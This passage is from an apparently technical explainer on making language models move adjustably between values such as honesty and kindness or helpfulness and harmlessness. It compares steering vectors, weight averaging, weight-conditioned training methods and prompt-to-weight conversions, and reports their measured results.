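| Sum of five vectors | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Sum after random sparsification | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Random sparsification sets about half of the numbers in each vector to zero and doubles the rest. This keeps the expected size of each change the same while reducing the number of weights that several vectors change at once. It recovered about a fifth of the loss on the questionnaire. Prompting was still clearly better on the questionnaire, but not in the self-descriptions.

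Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to overlap between the vectors, which had cosine similarities above 0.3. They also kept α at or below 0.4 for each of the five vectors, because the model followed instructions less well when the total exceeded 2. This narrower range may also have contributed, since narrowing the range lowers a correlation even if the noise stays the same.

Subtracting vectors gives more evidence that they overlap. Removing a "low agreeableness" vector lowered the model's agreeableness score from 4.24 to 3.60, when it should have increased. The scores for the other four traits also fell below the original model's. Some answers included disclaimers that the model was an AI without feelings. Each vector apparently contains a general habit of personal conversation as well as its trait, so subtraction removes that habit, whereas averaging two vectors keeps it.

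### From rewarded soups to stated weights

*Rewarded soups* (2023) applied weight averaging to preferences. It uses reward models, which score a language model's answers for qualities such as helpfulness. For each reward, it trains a copy of the language model with reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, then averages the copies' weights in whatever proportions a user wants. A later method, Bone Soups, trains each copy on an uneven combination of rewards and adjusts the averaging to match. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that both methods still produce their intermediate settings with a combination rule, without training at those settings.

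Their own method, MAESTRO, trains a single model on stated weights:

1. A program draws a value of α.
2. It writes the weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."
3. The model answers, and two reward models score the answer.
4. Training favors answers with a high value of (1 − α) · helpfulness + α · harmlessness.

One of their example prompts is a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. At α = 0, the trained Llama 2 7B listed animals. At α = 0.5, it also advised checking local laws and getting a license, and at α = 1 it refused to answer. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives a similar example, with a separately trained model for each weight. Asked for explicit sexual content, the model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 only refused, while the model with a weight of 0.5 refused but offered to write a milder romantic scene.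 In both examples, the single answer given at 0.5 lies between the extremes.

### How closely behavior follows the weight

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on two pairs of goals (humor with helpfulness, and harmlessness with helpfulness). Their method, MOC, trains one model on eleven weights from 0 to 1. They measured order agreement, which is 1 if the balance between the two rewards always shifts in the requested direction, and spread, which is the average distance between the results at different weights.

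| Method | What training covers | Order agreement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | Eleven weights, in one model | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Separate models | Five weights, one model for each | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Rewarded soups | The endpoints only | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| RiC | Target reward scores, in one model | 0.85 | 1.31 |

Rewarded soups kept the settings in order almost as well as MOC, without any training at intermediate settings. Its order was perfect on one pair of goals, and on the other it got only one of 55 comparisons between settings wrong. MOC covered a wider range of behavior over the same settings, usually with higher rewards. Order agreement does not measure whether behavior changes evenly from one setting to the next.

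He and colleagues also tested MOC on random weights not used in training, and the results still followed the requested order. However, training had covered every multiple of 0.1, so every new weight was within 0.05 of one used in training.

The choice of training weights matters more than these results suggest. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed schemes and found that concentrating on weights near 0.5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness. The same scheme was the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the model lost most of its range. Concentrating on weights near 0 and 1 restored that range. MAESTRO therefore shifts training towards the weights on which the model currently does worst. It matched or beat all three fixed schemes on both pairs.

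### A trained middle can still be a mixture

A training target for α = 0.5 does not guarantee a compromise. MOC combines the weighted sum of rewards with a penalty based on

(average reward for goal 1 − weight 1)² + (average reward for goal 2 − weight 2)²

He and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. When they trained on the weighted sum alone, one activity tended to dominate, but with MOC the ratio of fish to wood stayed close to the stated weights.

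The penalty uses average rewards, though, which works for a day's fishing but not for a review, where each reply should be balanced. The tutor's tactful truth, for example, scored only 0.4 on both honesty and kindness. At α = 0.5, always telling the tactful truth gives a penalty of 0.02, while an even mixture of blunt truths and kind lies gives a penalty of zero. To train a compromise, the developer would have to reward balance within each reply, for instance by using the lower of its two scores.

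The distribution of rewards is more informative than the average. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) plots reward distributions for weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reports a clear shift in the requested direction. In such a plot, a single peak that moves as the weight changes suggests a compromise, while two fixed peaks whose relative heights change suggest a mixture.

### Using steering to train a model

A developer can also use a steering vector to produce training examples. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, this replaces the usual search for rare examples of a behavior. They built persona vectors from 200 pairs of contrasting answers and had Qwen3-4B answer each question at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer's reward was

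reward = correctness + w · c

where c is the steering strength and w sets how much the behavior counts. Training then made the better-rewarded answers more likely without steering.

On a set of difficult exam questions, this method raised a score for expert-level explanation from 26.3 to 64.3, while accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%. Training towards elementary explanations lowered the score to 12.4, with 73.7% accuracy. The method also helped the model resist misleading statements from users, raising its accuracy on questions with such statements from 23.6% to 64.2%.

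Intermediate strengths give the model a range of answers to learn from, but among equally correct answers the reward always favors the one with the strongest steering. This trains the model towards one end of the range instead of making the strength adjustable. A developer who wanted an adjustable strength could state a target in the prompt and reward answers produced at that strength. This would still assume that c measures the behavior, because Zhang and colleagues reward the strength they applied rather than the expertise or confidence visible in the answer.

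### Training on blended text embeddings

*PixelSmile* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains an image editor to vary how strongly a face shows an expression. It interpolates between the text embeddings of a neutral prompt and a prompt for the expression. The 60,000 training images show faces with expressions of varying strength, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro rated from 0 to 1. If an image has a happiness rating of 0.4, the editor receives the embedding at α = 0.4 and learns to produce that image. The editor therefore learns from examples what intermediate embeddings should produce.

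For six basic expressions, training raised the correlation between α and the rated strength of the result from 0.69 to 0.81. Most of the gain depended on another part of the training, which pushes apart easily confused expressions such as fear and surprise; without it, the correlation was 0.70. Gemini both labeled the training images and rated the results, so the improvement partly reflects agreement with Gemini. But human raters gave PixelSmile 4.48 for continuity, compared with 3.16 and 1.36 for two other editors.

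Hua and colleagues then blended pairs of the six expressions, although training had not covered blends. Nine of the 15 pairs gave plausible combined expressions. Fear and surprise collapsed into one expression, and anger and happiness gave unstable results. Blending honesty and kindness is more like blending two expressions than like making a smile stronger or weaker, so a tutor trained only to vary each value separately could fail in the same ways.

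### Prompts as changes of weights

A result from 2025 seems to offer a way to average prompts through the weights without any fine-tuning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a change of weights can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect on a given token. Let a be the attention output at that token without the prompt, a + δ the output with it, and W the first matrix of the feed-forward part. The smallest change to W that has the same effect as the prompt is

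M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length. Multiplying M by a gives Wδ, so (W + M)a = W(a + δ), as required.

The change is specific to the token. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then M correctly turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), but it turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), so it has no effect on a token whose attention output is (0, 1). *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also associates different changes with different token positions and layers.

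Now let M₀ and M₁ be the changes for the honesty and kindness prompts at the same token, with the same text around it. Their average is

(1 − α)M₀ + αM₁ = W[(1 − α)δ₀ + αδ₁]aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is the change that reproduces an average of the two attention outputs, so within a layer, averaging the weight changes is another way of averaging activations. The theorem justifies this averaging but gives no new reason to expect that it will produce a compromise.

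A developer would need one fixed change that works for every token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for the matrix that best fits many tokens at once, by minimizing

sum over tokens of ‖M·aᵢ − W·δᵢ‖²

Gemma 3 1B added or multiplied three numbers at least as accurately with the fixed change as with the written instruction. With a change made from an instruction to remove toxicity, 6.2% of the output was toxic, compared with 6.7% under the written instruction. But accuracy at naming capitals fell from 79% with the prompt to 48% with the fixed change. When the change stored a list of 32 made-up facts, the model recalled 91% of them if the questions used familiar wording and 43% if the wording was unfamiliar.

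Mazzawi and colleagues did not average the changes from two prompts. If both fits used the same tokens, the average would be the best fit to the averaged activations. But the method fits each change to sample answers that follow the instruction, and honest and kind reviews contain different words, so the two fits would use different tokens. A value description also has to apply to stories and questions that no sample covers, and the list of facts did badly on such cases.

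### Who defines the middle

Training gives α = 0.5 a definite target, which someone has to choose. For PixelSmile, half a smile is one that Gemini rates at 0.5. For MAESTRO, an even balance depends on the scales of two reward models, so doubling every helpfulness score would move the balance towards helpfulness even if the instruction stayed the same. The choice of reward model matters too. When Lee and colleagues had different reward models score the same answers, MAESTRO kept its lead over the other methods, but RiC's results collapsed.

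Training also leaves most combinations of values untried, so a model has to generalize to them. In steps of 0.1, two values have 11 possible settings, but five values, as in OpenAI's Model Spec, have 1,001. Lee and colleagues tested generalization by training a model on one pair of goals, then changing only the prompt to name a different pair. The trained model covered four to five times the range that the original Llama 2 7B did with the same prompts. Both pairs included helpfulness, so only one goal was new.
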